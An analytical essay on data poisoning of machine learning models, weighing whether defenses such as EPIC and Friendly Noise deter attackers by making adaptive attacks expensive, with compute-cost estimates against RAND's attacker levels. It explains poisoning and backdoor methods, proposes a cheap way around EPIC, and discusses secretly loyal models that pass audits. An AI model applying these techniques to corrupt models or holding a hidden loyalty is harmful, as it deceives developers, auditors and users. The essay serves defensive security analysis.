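# Attacker Compute Budgets and the Value of Data Poisoning Defenses That Are Costly to Break

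## How a poisoning attack is built and why its cost is counted in training runs

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training examples so that any machine learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the finished model. Developers gather much of their training data from sources they do not control, such as web pages and user feedback, which gives attackers a chance to tamper with it. *Victim* refers to either the developer or the poisoned model.

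*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a poisoning attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures sorted into ten classes. A model trained on 40,000 of them labels about 92% of unseen pictures correctly. When the researchers altered 1,000 of the 40,000 and trained again, accuracy fell to 78%. A far simpler one-layer network gets 83% on clean pictures, so poisoning 2.5% of the data more than wiped out the benefit of using a deep network.

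An attacker might want something other than lower accuracy. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, sorts attacks by goal and illustrates them with a classifier of street signs. An indiscriminate attack makes the classifier generally confuse stop signs with speed limit signs. A targeted attack makes it misread one particular stop sign as a speed limit sign but otherwise leaves it working normally. A backdoor attack makes it misread any stop sign that carries a hidden trigger, a pattern known only to the attacker, while it still classifies every other sign correctly. A developer who checks accuracy before release has a fair chance of noticing the indiscriminate attack but will probably miss the other two, because they barely change performance on ordinary inputs.

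Developers can respond at several points. A training-time defense is a change to data handling or to training itself that is meant to make the poison fail. Some of these defenses filter the data and delete suspicious examples. Others alter the training procedure so that a few bad examples have less pull on the result. (There are also methods that inspect or repair a finished model, or screen its inputs once it is in use.)

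Testing a poisoning defense against known attacks proves little about its security. As Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) explain in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defense that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. They instead assume that the attacker knows the defender's algorithm and the clean training data. This assumption favors the attacker, but security engineers have long considered it bad practice to rely on secrecy, and a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an *adaptive attack*.

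Their own experiments show how much the knowledge can matter. One natural defense deletes any training point that lies too far from the average of its class. On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, an idealized version that uses the true averages holds the error to 7% at most, even when the attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data. A real defender has to compute the averages from the data it received, including the poison. An attacker who knows this can place the poison so that it shifts the averages and gets past the filter, which raises the error to 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

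### Training inside the attack

Placing poison well is an optimization problem with another optimization problem inside it. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write it in a form that, with lighter notation, looks like this:

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \, w)$$

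Here $D_p$ is the poison, $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, and $w$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first half, the outer level, the attacker picks the poison that makes the trained model do as badly as possible on a set of held-out examples, $D_{val}$. The second half, the inner level, is the victim's training run, which finds the parameters $w^*$ that fit the clean data and the poison together. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead seeks a low loss on chosen examples with chosen wrong labels, and the inner level stays the same. Much of the field still starts from this two-level formulation; *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies it to logistic regression, one of the simplest models.

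The poison affects the outer goal only by way of $w^*$. To know in which direction to nudge a poisoned picture, the attacker needs the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w^*} \cdot \frac{\partial w^*}{\partial D_p}$$

The first factor on the right is easy to get from a trained model. The second takes more compute, since it measures how the trained model would change if the poison changed slightly. Both depend on $w^*$, which the attacker only has after training on the current poison.

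Once the attacker takes the step and changes the poison, training ends at a different $w^*$, so the old derivative no longer applies. To calculate the next improvement exactly, the attacker must train again. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes this loop, in which the inner level trains the model until it settles and the outer level uses the newly trained model to update the poison. The basic algorithm from Muñoz-González and colleagues includes "train learning algorithm" as a line inside the loop, and they warn that this can be prohibitive for deep networks. Engstrom and colleagues did it on a small model, training a new network from random starting weights for every update of their 1,000 pictures.

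Because the victim's model does not exist yet, the attacker runs this loop on a *surrogate*, a model the attacker trains to predict how the victim's model will react to the poison. The prediction can be wrong, since the attacker may have only similar data or may not know which learning algorithm the victim will use. In Muñoz-González and colleagues' tests on spam and malware detection, poison tuned on one linear model did nearly as much harm to another linear model, but less to a small neural network. Poison tuned on the neural network did much less harm to the linear models. Engstrom and colleagues had to smooth their training procedure to get usable derivatives, and the same poison lowered accuracy by about 10 points under an ordinary procedure, compared with 14 under the smoothed one. A mismatched surrogate therefore weakens an attack without necessarily ruining it. An attacker who wants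 full strength has a reason to match the victim's model as closely as possible, up to using the same size and the same defense.

### Counting the runs

The compute needed for an attack adds up in layers. Let $C_{train}$ be the compute for one victim-scale run, meaning one full training run as large as the victim's own, without any defense.

If the defense slows training by a factor $d$, it slows every rehearsal by the same factor, because the attacker has to train the surrogate with the defense to predict the defended model. One rehearsal therefore takes $d \times C_{train}$ of compute. The factor $d$ should be close to 1 for a filter that passes over the data once before training, but it could be considerably higher for a method that changes every training step.

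The attacker needs the derivative back through training as well as a finished surrogate. Let $a$ be the overhead of computing this derivative. The computation goes through the run from the last step to the first, using the model's state at each step. Storing every state takes too much space, so Engstrom and colleagues save a few and rerun stretches of training to recover the rest. Their method needs $1 + \log_k(S)$ training runs, where $S$ is the number of steps in a run and $k$ is a constant that trades storage against recomputation. With 10,000 steps and $k = 100$, that is three runs. The derivative pass adds two to three times the operations of the backward pass in ordinary training. A value of 3 for $a$ is therefore on the low side, at least for exact derivatives by this method.

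Next, the attacker cannot know the random starting weights the victim will draw, and perhaps not the architecture either. Poison tuned to one surrogate may exploit quirks that the victim's model won't share, so attackers often tune against several at once. Let $M$ be the number of surrogates. And the whole procedure repeats for each update of the poison, $T$ times in all. That gives

$$C = T \times M \times a \times d \times C_{train}$$

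Published attacks give a rough idea of the size of $T$ and $M$. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, reran an earlier attack by W. R. Huang and colleagues with 60 poison updates and 24 surrogates. If each update had required a full training run for every surrogate, the attack would have taken 1,440 runs before accounting for $a$ and $d$. Instead, it computed only two training steps ahead at a time, one of several shortcuts that may or may not work against a strong defense.

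In an invented example, an attack uses 50 updates and 8 surrogates with an overhead factor of 3, and the defense doubles the compute needed for training. Breaking the defense then takes the compute of $50 \times 8 \times 3 \times 2 = 2{,}400$ victim-scale runs.

If the victim is a small image classifier that costs $10 to train, the attack costs $24,000. A graduate student with a modest grant could pay for that, so in practice the defense is trivial to break. If the victim is a large model that costs $100 million to train, the attack costs $240 billion, which is unaffordable. The defense is the same in both cases, and the attacker pays 1,200 times what the victim pays to train with the defense, so the cost of the attack differs only because the victim's training cost does.

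Academics mostly test poisoning defenses on models that cost about $10 to train, because they can afford to train those thousands of times. An adaptive attack that succeeds on such a model shows that the defense can be broken in principle. It does not show whether anyone could afford to repeat the attack on a model that costs millions of times more, because the values of $T$ and $M$ that suffice on small pictures may differ from those needed for a large model.

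The product is also sensitive to each factor. If 5 updates on a single surrogate were enough, the count would drop from 2,400 runs to 30, and the price for the large model from $240 billion to $3 billion. That is still a great deal of money, but it would support a weaker claim about the attack's cost. A larger $T$ also makes the attack take longer, because surrogates can train side by side but each poison update has to wait for the one before. Fifty month-long runs in sequence take more than four years, unless the attacker buys enough machines to shorten each run.

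Finally, the formula covers only attacks that optimize their poison. The simplest backdoor attacks stamp a fixed pattern on some training pictures, relabel them, and need no surrogate. Cinà and colleagues note that such attacks take little compute but may be less effective and easier to detect. If the stamped pattern works, the attacker needs almost no training runs, however large the victim model is. A defense raises that number by blocking these simple attacks and leaving only the ones that require rehearsal on a surrogate.

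### The budget papers state and the one they leave out

Poisoning papers usually set a *poison budget*, which limits how much training data the attacker may change or add. They less often set a *compute budget*, which limits how much computation the attacker may use to prepare that data. Steinhardt and colleagues represent the attacker's resources with a single number, the poisoned fraction of the data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) likewise gives the attacker a "budget of poisoning points".

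The compute an attack needs can be unrelated to its poison budget. Lu and colleagues held the poison budget at 3% and ran the attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits. The attack took 27 hours against logistic regression. Against a small convolutional network it took 2,153 hours, or about three months, which is some eighty times the compute, and it lowered accuracy by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Lu and colleagues' own attack did more damage to the same network in 75 hours, and its running time does not grow with the amount of poison.

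They also point out that a stated poison budget can hide how much compute an attack needs. Some earlier studies kept the poisoned fraction fixed but shrank the training set, in one case to 1,000 images. For attacks that craft their points one by one, fewer images mean fewer points to craft, so these tests don't reveal a running time that would be prohibitive on the full data. The small set also makes the attack look stronger, since two older attacks that they tested at a constant 3% grew weaker as the training set grew.

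A threat model that specifies only the fraction of training data the attacker can poison leaves open whether the attacker can train one surrogate model or ten thousand. This omission matters if a defense's only merit is that breaking it takes thousands of training runs at the victim's scale, because such a defense works only against attackers who lack the compute for those runs. It would not matter for a defense proven to hold against every possible attack.

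Suppose a developer has such a defense. Adaptive attacks beat it on small models, but the best available estimate is that beating it on the developer's own model would cost billions. Some would count that as real protection, because hardly any attacker has billions to spend. Others reply that the defense was supposed to stop the few attackers who do, or who can get at the developer's computers from the inside. The two sides disagree about whether a defense is worth having if it is expensive to break but not proven safe.

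## The case that a defense helps if breaking it is expensive

Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they can resist a burglar with good tools. A safe is good enough for a bank if it holds out longer than the police take to arrive. A similar idea in computer security is the *work factor*, the effort needed to defeat a protection compared with the likely attacker's resources.

Whether a password is good enough depends on who is trying to get in. A four-letter password has $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possibilities. Someone who types one every ten seconds needs 53 days to try them all, which will deter a nosy colleague. A computer that tries a million a second finishes in half a second.

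Cryptographers measure the security of almost all their systems by the effort needed to break them. An attacker can in principle find a secret key by trying every possible one, so a standard cipher is secure only in the sense that the best known attack takes far too long. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Each further bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. People rely on such ciphers to protect their bank accounts, so it would be odd to reject a poisoning defense merely because an attacker with unlimited compute could break it.

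Security engineers recognized by the 1970s that the work factor of many computer protections can't be calculated, because nobody defeats them by trying every possibility. Attackers wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to predict how long that will take. An estimate of the training runs needed to break a poisoning defense has the same weakness, because it doesn't account for shortcuts. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts through the standard ciphers, but only its inventors may have looked for ways around a new poisoning defense.

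Even taken at face value, the compute needed to break a poisoning defense is far less than the compute needed to break a cipher. A rich enough attacker could pay for even the 2,400 runs in the invented example. Anyone who argues for such a defense has to explain why it is worth having when a finite amount of compute can break it.

### When an attack pays

An attacker who is after money will go ahead only if

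$$p \times V > C + K$$

where $p$ is the chance that the attack works, $V$ is what the attacker gains if it does, and $C$ is the price of the compute. $K$ covers everything else, such as staff, getting the poison into the training data, and the risk of arrest. A defense can deter the attack by lowering $p$ or by raising $C$.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply a similar condition to ordinary cybercrime. They consider a capable criminal group that has limited money and staff time and wants to maximize profit. They exclude states, which already have the resources they need. The value of an attack to such a group is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and developing the attack. Their formula has no separate term for failure, but they note that if 10% of attempts fail, the potential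 value falls by just 10%, so multiplying the gain by $p$ fits their reasoning.

Suppose that a defense raises the compute price of a poisoning attack tenfold, from $24,000 to $240,000. The attackers in this table are invented.

| Attacker | $p \times V$ | Other costs | Most it would pay for compute | At $24,000 | At $240,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone fraudster | $25,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | stays out | stays out |
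| Small criminal group | $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | attacks | stays out |
| Larger criminal group | $600,000 | $120,000 | $480,000 | attacks | attacks |

The price rise deters only the small group. The fraudster was never going to attack, and the larger group, which hopes for a 30% chance at $2 million, still attacks. In general, a tenfold rise deters attackers whose spending limit for compute lies between the old price and the new one. Its benefit depends on how many attackers are in that range, which no one has counted.

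Still, the larger group's expected profit has dropped from $456,000 to $240,000, and it may be able to earn more from other crimes. Carlini and colleagues explain the popularity of ransomware by its high profit per victim, its wide choice of victims and the low cost of collecting the money. If the group could make $300,000 from ransomware with the same people in the same time, it should give up on poisoning even though poisoning is still profitable. A defense therefore only has to make poisoning less attractive than other crimes, though the group may then harm ransomware victims instead. The group also needs $240,000 in advance to pay for the poisoning attack, and it can't get a bank loan for that.

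A defense may also lower $p$. If the larger group's chance of success falls from 30% to 15%, its expected gain is $300,000. After other costs, it can spend $180,000 on compute, which is less than the new price, so it does not attack either.

The attacker can also increase the expected return. One poisoned web page may end up in several developers' training data, and under Carlini and colleagues' formula, having ten victims instead of one would offset a tenfold rise in cost, provided the same poison works on all of them. An attacker who does not care which image the model gets wrong can also look for an easy target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports that some targets are harder to poison than others. A score based on a model's predictions throughout training reliably predicted which ones on CIFAR-10, but its predictions were inconsistent on TinyImageNet,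 another standard image dataset. Where the score works, an attacker who uses it to choose targets has a better chance of success than the average rate in a paper suggests.

The compute an attack needs can also fall. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that trains a second network to produce the poison, which made poison up to 239 times faster than a direct gradient method. There is no reason to expect such a speedup against every defense, but it would far more than offset a tenfold increase in the compute needed.

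The case for deterrence is much stronger if breaking the defense takes thousands of training runs and the victim's model is expensive to train. The larger group will pay at most $480,000 for compute. If breaking the defense takes 2,400 victim-scale runs, the group can only afford to attack models that cost $200 or less to train. If it takes 30 runs, the limit is $16,000. A company that spends a million dollars on training would be far out of the group's reach in either case, so it would benefit from the defense even without a proof that the defense is unbreakable.

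### EPIC, which deletes isolated examples

The argument so far assumes that breaking a defense takes a lot of compute. Overlapping teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, published two defenses in 2022 and argued that this is true of both. The defenses target attacks that alter about 1% of the training images, too slightly for people to notice, and leave the labels correct.

These attacks work through gradients. The gradient of a training example gives the direction in which that example pushes the model's parameters. The attacker wants the model to give a target picture $x_t$ the wrong label $y_{adv}$, but cannot simply put the target into the training data with that label. So the attacker adds a small change $\delta_i$ to each poisoned picture $x_i$, chosen so that on average the poisons push the same way as the mislabeled target would:

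$$\nabla L(x_t, y_{adv}, \theta) \approx \frac{1}{|V_p|} \sum_{i \in V_p} \nabla L(x_i + \delta_i, y_i, \theta)$$

Here $V_p$ is the set of poisoned pictures, $y_i$ is the correct label of each, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The match has to hold throughout training, as $\theta$ changes.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that an attack needed only 8% of its 500 poisons to succeed when the victim trained from scratch. Each of these effective poisons starts from a different picture, and its gradient moves toward the target's gradient along a different path. After a few epochs (passes over the training data), its gradient resembles neither those of its own class nor those of the other poisons.

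Their defense, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), deletes examples that are alone in this sense. The developer first trains normally for a warm-up period, which lasts ten epochs or more when training from scratch. Then, every few epochs, EPIC picks the *medoids* of each class, the examples with the most central gradients, which make up 10% to 30% of the data. It assigns every example to the medoid with the closest gradient and deletes any medoid that has no other examples assigned to it. Training then continues on the remaining data. EPIC compares only the gradients at the input to the model's last layer because comparing full gradients would take too long.

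Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on 100 data sets poisoned by gradient matching, which directly optimizes the match in the formula. EPIC cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 95% to 90%. It cut the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack built on the same idea, from 79% to 12%.

None of those poisons was designed with EPIC in mind. Yang and colleagues do consider an attacker who knows the defense, and they say the effective poisons would then need to form clusters so that none is isolated. One way is to craft poisons whose gradients move together during training, which they say makes the optimization "prohibitive" and may weaken the attack. Another is to choose the starting pictures so that the poisons end up clustered. They argue that picking similar pictures won't achieve this, and they leave better selection methods to future work.

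The paper's discussion calls the attack "prohibitive" but doesn't estimate how many runs, hours or dollars it would take, and reports no attempt at it. With the lightest setting of EPIC, a training run took 110 minutes instead of 78, so the slowdown factor $d$ is about 1.4, which adds little to the compute needed for a single rehearsal. If evading EPIC takes a great deal of compute, it must be because the attacker needs many more updates or many more surrogates.

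An attack on EPIC could well take more compute than gradient matching, because it has to control the poisons' gradients at many points in training, while gradient matching needs only a single clean model trained in advance. But attackers already had a starting point in the attack by W. R. Huang and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues reran. That attack tunes its poison on partly trained models so that it works at different stages of training. Also requiring the poisons to stay close together would take more compute, but it is unclear how much more.

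An attacker may also be able to get past EPIC without a harder optimization. EPIC keeps a medoid once one other example attaches to it, so an attacker who can add pictures might plant a near-copy beside each finished poison. This would use up poison budget but almost no compute. It might fail, for instance if the developer removes near-duplicates before training. A small laboratory could test this in a few days, and until someone does, it is hard to put much weight on "prohibitive".

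*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) reports a later test of EPIC in which the developer retrains only the last layer of a trained model on 500 new pictures, 14% of them poisoned. EPIC stopped all three attacks tried, which were existing attacks that hadn't been adapted to EPIC. But accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% at the milder settings, and to between 16% and 33% at the strictest. Yang and colleagues had seen no such loss when they retrained the last layer, and the 2024 paper attributes the difference to their use of the full training set for that step. With only 50 pictures per class, EPIC can't remove many without hurting accuracy. The zero success rate is good evidence that EPIC catches known poisons, but it gives little indication of how much compute an attacker would need to evade it.

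### Friendly Noise and the $2^p$ argument

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) starts from the same account of how poisons work. A poison has to match one particular gradient, so a small further change to the poisoned image tends to spoil it. The defense keeps every image in the training data and adds noise to all of them.

It does this with two layers of noise. After five epochs of training, the developer computes a "friendly" noise pattern for each picture $x_i$, meaning the largest disturbance that leaves the model's output nearly the same:

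$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \epsilon) \,\|\, f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda \|\epsilon\|_2$$

The first term measures how much the noise $\epsilon$ changes the model's predicted probabilities. The second rewards larger noise, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two, and $\zeta$ caps the change to any one pixel. The friendly noise then stays fixed, and the developer adds new random noise each time the picture is used in training. The simplest kind of random noise raises or lowers each pixel by a fixed amount, with equal probability.

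Without the defense, gradient matching succeeded on 75% of 20 poisoned data sets. With both friendly noise and the random layer, it succeeded on none, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. Friendly noise alone, at double strength, still let 10% of attacks succeed. The random layer alone, also at double strength, let 5% succeed but lowered accuracy to 89.3%.

The argument from cost concerns the random layer. Liu and colleagues grant that an attacker who knows the procedure may get around the friendly noise. But they say that to be sure the poison works, the attacker must account for all $2^p$ coin-toss patterns, where $p$ is the number of pixels, not the chance of success. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels, and $2^{1024}$ has 309 digits. If the attacker really had to go through every pattern, the defense would be far more secure than the 128-bit encryption that protects a bank account.

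An attacker does not have to try every possible noise pattern, because many patterns affect a poison in much the same way and the poison only needs to work on average. This differs from searching for a cryptographic key, where only one key works and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about it. To estimate how well a poison works on average, the attacker can test it against $n$ random patterns. The error of the estimate is about $\sigma / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is how much the result varies from one pattern to the next. A hundred patterns therefore reduce the error to about a tenth of $\sigma$, however many patterns are possible.

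The victim doesn't train on every possible pattern either. In an 80-epoch run, it trains on each picture with about 80 random patterns, so the poison has to survive only those. If the attacker uses a surrogate that trains with the defense, the surrogate also covers about 80 patterns per picture, with no extra compute.

Liu and colleagues mention that both gradient matching and Sleeper Agent still work when developers randomly crop and flip the training pictures, because those attacks include some cropped and flipped copies while crafting the poison. For their own adaptive test, they took the same approach with noise, changing Sleeper Agent so that it added randomly sampled noise to the pictures during crafting. A further version also added friendly noise saved from earlier runs.

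The unadapted attack succeeded 21.5% of the time against the defended model, averaged over 24 poisoned data sets. Attacks adapted with sampled noise succeeded 31.1% of the time, and those adapted with both kinds of noise succeeded 30.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attacks "cannot succeed", since the differences are within the margins of error. But those margins are wide, at 8 to 9.5 points on each figure, so the results are about as consistent with an adaptation that doubled the attack's success rate as with one that did nothing. A defense that leaves a 31% chance of success has not lowered $p$ for the criminal group with a 30% chance at $2 million.

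This test also bears on whether the attack takes too much compute to try. Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on one type of ordinary data center chip, so crafting poison against sampled noise was clearly practical at this scale. If the adapted attack really is no better, a likelier reason than lack of compute is that few poisons both look innocent and survive so much noise. More compute would then not help the attacker much, which would be good for the defender. But this claim differs from the one about $2^p$ patterns, and supporting it would take a different experiment that gives the attacker more and more compute and checks whether success levels off.

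Independent adaptive tests of the two defenses are hard to find. *HINT* (2023) and *Mendata* (2023) use both as baselines for a new defense to outperform. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) also presents a new defense, and says that the noise may leave some of the poison in place and that EPIC may throw out clean data. People who want to beat a baseline have no particular reason to look for the attack that breaks it with the least compute.

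### Attackers who can train from scratch

Both cost arguments are therefore weaker than they look, although no one has shown that either defense is cheap to break. The general position, that a defense is worth having if breaking it is expensive, does not depend on these two defenses. People who hold it can accept that some attackers will spend enough to break a defense.

In an online discussion, a researcher who works on defenses that raise an attacker's training costs admitted that these defenses would not affect groups with the budget to train a model from scratch. The researcher also acknowledged that the published experiments had used only "baby" sized attacks, but still thought the work worthwhile because it could stop any attacker without the budget to train from scratch.

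A defense that takes many training runs to break can stop poisoners who have enough compute to train a model as large as the victim's. A group that wants its own harmful model can train one in a single run, whatever defenses others use. But a poisoner wants to corrupt someone else's model, so training a separate one only serves as a rehearsal. If an adaptive attack needs 30 rehearsals, a group with enough compute for ten victim-scale runs still can't carry it out.

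The same researcher suggested that a defense that takes a lot of compute to break could also help expose attackers. If governments could trace very large training runs, attackers who needed compute on that scale would be easier to detect. The effect could be greater for a poisoner, since dozens or thousands of runs the size of the victim's are harder to hide than one. It would not help against a government that does its trial runs in its own data centers.

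## The case that states and insiders can pay the price

The attackers with the most to gain from corrupting a major AI model are also the least limited by money. A foreign government might gain far more than any criminal group from corrupting a model that advises a rival's army or writes code for the rival's banks, and it can fund the attack with taxes. The possible gain is also larger for a bigger model, because more people rely on it. On this view, a defense that is merely expensive to break stops only the attackers with the least to gain.

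Recent writing on *secret loyalties* suggests who the others might be. A secretly loyal model advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without its operators, auditors or users knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, names adversary states and AI company executives as possible beneficiaries. It also says that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these models pass audits that look only at their answers.

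In an online essay, a researcher who studies the threat ranks company leaders and states as the biggest worries. Leaders have direct access to the training systems, can bypass monitoring, and will probably keep their jobs after AI has taken over much of the research. The researcher expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by then. A state that subverted a widely used foreign model would gain leverage over the country that relies on it. The researcher counts roughly 25 high-priority suspects, or 500 to 2,000 including lower-priority employees with access to training.

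These are guesses about motive. The closest thing to a real case is a deployed model that looked up one individual's opinions before answering some political questions, which its developer called unintended. That case doesn't show that a rich attacker has ever paid to corrupt someone else's model. But if one of those 25 wanted to, a compute bill of $240,000 would not prevent it.

### Five levels of attacker

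A widely used scale from the research organization RAND can help estimate how much such attackers could spend. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, and sorts operations, rather than organizations, into five levels.

| Level | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
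| 2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

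Attackers at the top two levels also have advantages that money can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5.

RAND wrote the scale for the theft of model weights (a trained model's parameters) and explicitly left training data poisoning out of its analysis. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scale for a study of how companies can protect their research secrets, and lists poisoning as one way to get those secrets out. Rehearsing a poisoning attack requires a great many chips in addition to the hackers and spies needed to steal weights, so the budgets are only a rough guide to what each kind of attacker might spend on poisoning.

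### What the budgets buy

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the price of a training run as

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ for the chip they use. Utilization is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves, which they estimate at 15% to 35% for the main part of training. A chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00.

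Training a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, or word fragments, takes $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, that comes to 94,000 chip-hours and about $190,000. Across the ranges for utilization and hourly price, the total could be from $100,000 to $470,000. Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a little new data, can be much cheaper. Eight chips running for a day cost about $400.

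Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's Hailuo 02, a commercial video model, cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI, which published Denain and Wu's work, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million.

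Cost estimates for the most expensive training runs are imprecise. For one large OpenAI run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying these figures gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. A chart by Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, still puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but it covers only some models.

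The next table divides each of RAND's budgets by the price of a run. The prices include a round $100 million, the price of the large model in the earlier example of a 2,400-run attack.

| Level and budget | Fine-tune, $400 | Small language model, $190,000 | Hailuo 02, $18 million | Large model, $100 million | Grok 4, $490 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: $1,000 | 2.5 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
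| 2: $10,000 | 25 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 3: $1 million | 2,500 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 4: $10 million | 25,000 | 53 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5: $1 billion | 2.5 million | 5,300 | 56 | 10 | 2 |

The table favors the attacker by assuming that the whole budget goes to compute. If a level 4 operation's budget also has to cover salaries, 100 specialists at $100,000 a year would use all of it.

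States can clearly afford to break a defense when the victim model is small. If breaking it takes 2,400 training runs, a level 5 operation can afford to do so for any model that costs up to about $420,000 to train, which includes the small language model. For the large model, it can pay for only ten runs, far fewer than it needs. If breaking the defense takes 30 runs, the limit rises to $33 million. A level 5 operation can then afford to attack Hailuo 02, and an ordinary level 4 operation can attack the small language model for under $6 million.

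A state could spend more than a billion dollars. RAND cites a US Defense Department allocation of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on such operations. Thirty runs at $100 million each would take most of that American allocation, but a rich government that wanted the result badly enough could find the money. The $240 billion for 2,400 runs is about 65 times the allocation, and it is hard to imagine any government paying that to corrupt one model.

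So the reply depends heavily on how many runs an attack needs, and also on the date. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If that happens, a level 5 budget won't cover one rehearsal against the newest models, but rehearsing against older and smaller models will get cheaper as chips improve.

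### Governments with their own data centers

The table uses rental prices, which a government that already owns a large cluster doesn't pay. RAND warns that analysts often make this kind of mistake by estimating a system's security from the cost of attacking it from scratch, when a state with the infrastructure in place pays much less for each further attack.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $25 million, or a twentieth of the full price. A government with idle chips could therefore run 30 rehearsals at that scale for around $750 million, which is within a level 5 budget. Renting the chips would cost nearly $15 billion.

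However, RAND's point applies better to hacking tools than to compute. A spy agency can use the same software flaw against many targets, but it can use a chip-hour only once. While a cluster runs rehearsals for a month, the government can't use it to train its own models, and no government has shown signs of having more chips than it wants.

Time is a harder limit. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, a cluster with more than 200,000 chips. If all 200,000 matched an H100 and worked on nothing else, one run the size of Grok 4's would take 51 days. Thirty runs would take more than four years, and 2,400 would take over 330. The government would need about 840,000 such chips to finish the 30 runs in a year. A state could perhaps get that many by commandeering its companies' data centers, but that would be hard to keep secret.

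A state with a big cluster and several years can probably run a few dozen rehearsals against a frontier model, but it can't run thousands. Against a model that costs $18 million to train, the same cluster could run 30 rehearsals in under two months. For models like that, the compute needed to break the defense is no real obstacle to a state with its own chips.

### Insiders

An insider might use the victim's own machines, in which case the victim pays the compute bill. RAND places insiders at level 3, alongside criminal groups, because robust protection against either takes a similar investment, even though insiders have far less money and expertise. An insider is limited mainly by access permissions, quotas on computer time, logs of who ran what, and the chance that a colleague asks about a strange job.

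A suspicious small training run at a large AI company would look much like hundreds of legitimate ones. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, which can include models the company never releases.

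A suspicious run as large as the victim's would not go unnoticed. If an employee secretly diverted 1% of a 200,000-chip cluster for a whole year, that would yield 17.5 million chip-hours. This is about 7% of what training Grok 4 took, so a single full-scale rehearsal would need 14 years. The same chip-hours would cover around 190 runs of the small language model. An ordinary employee at a frontier company can therefore rehearse many times on small models, but not on the real one. Those rehearsals help the attacker only if poison tuned on small models also works on large ones.

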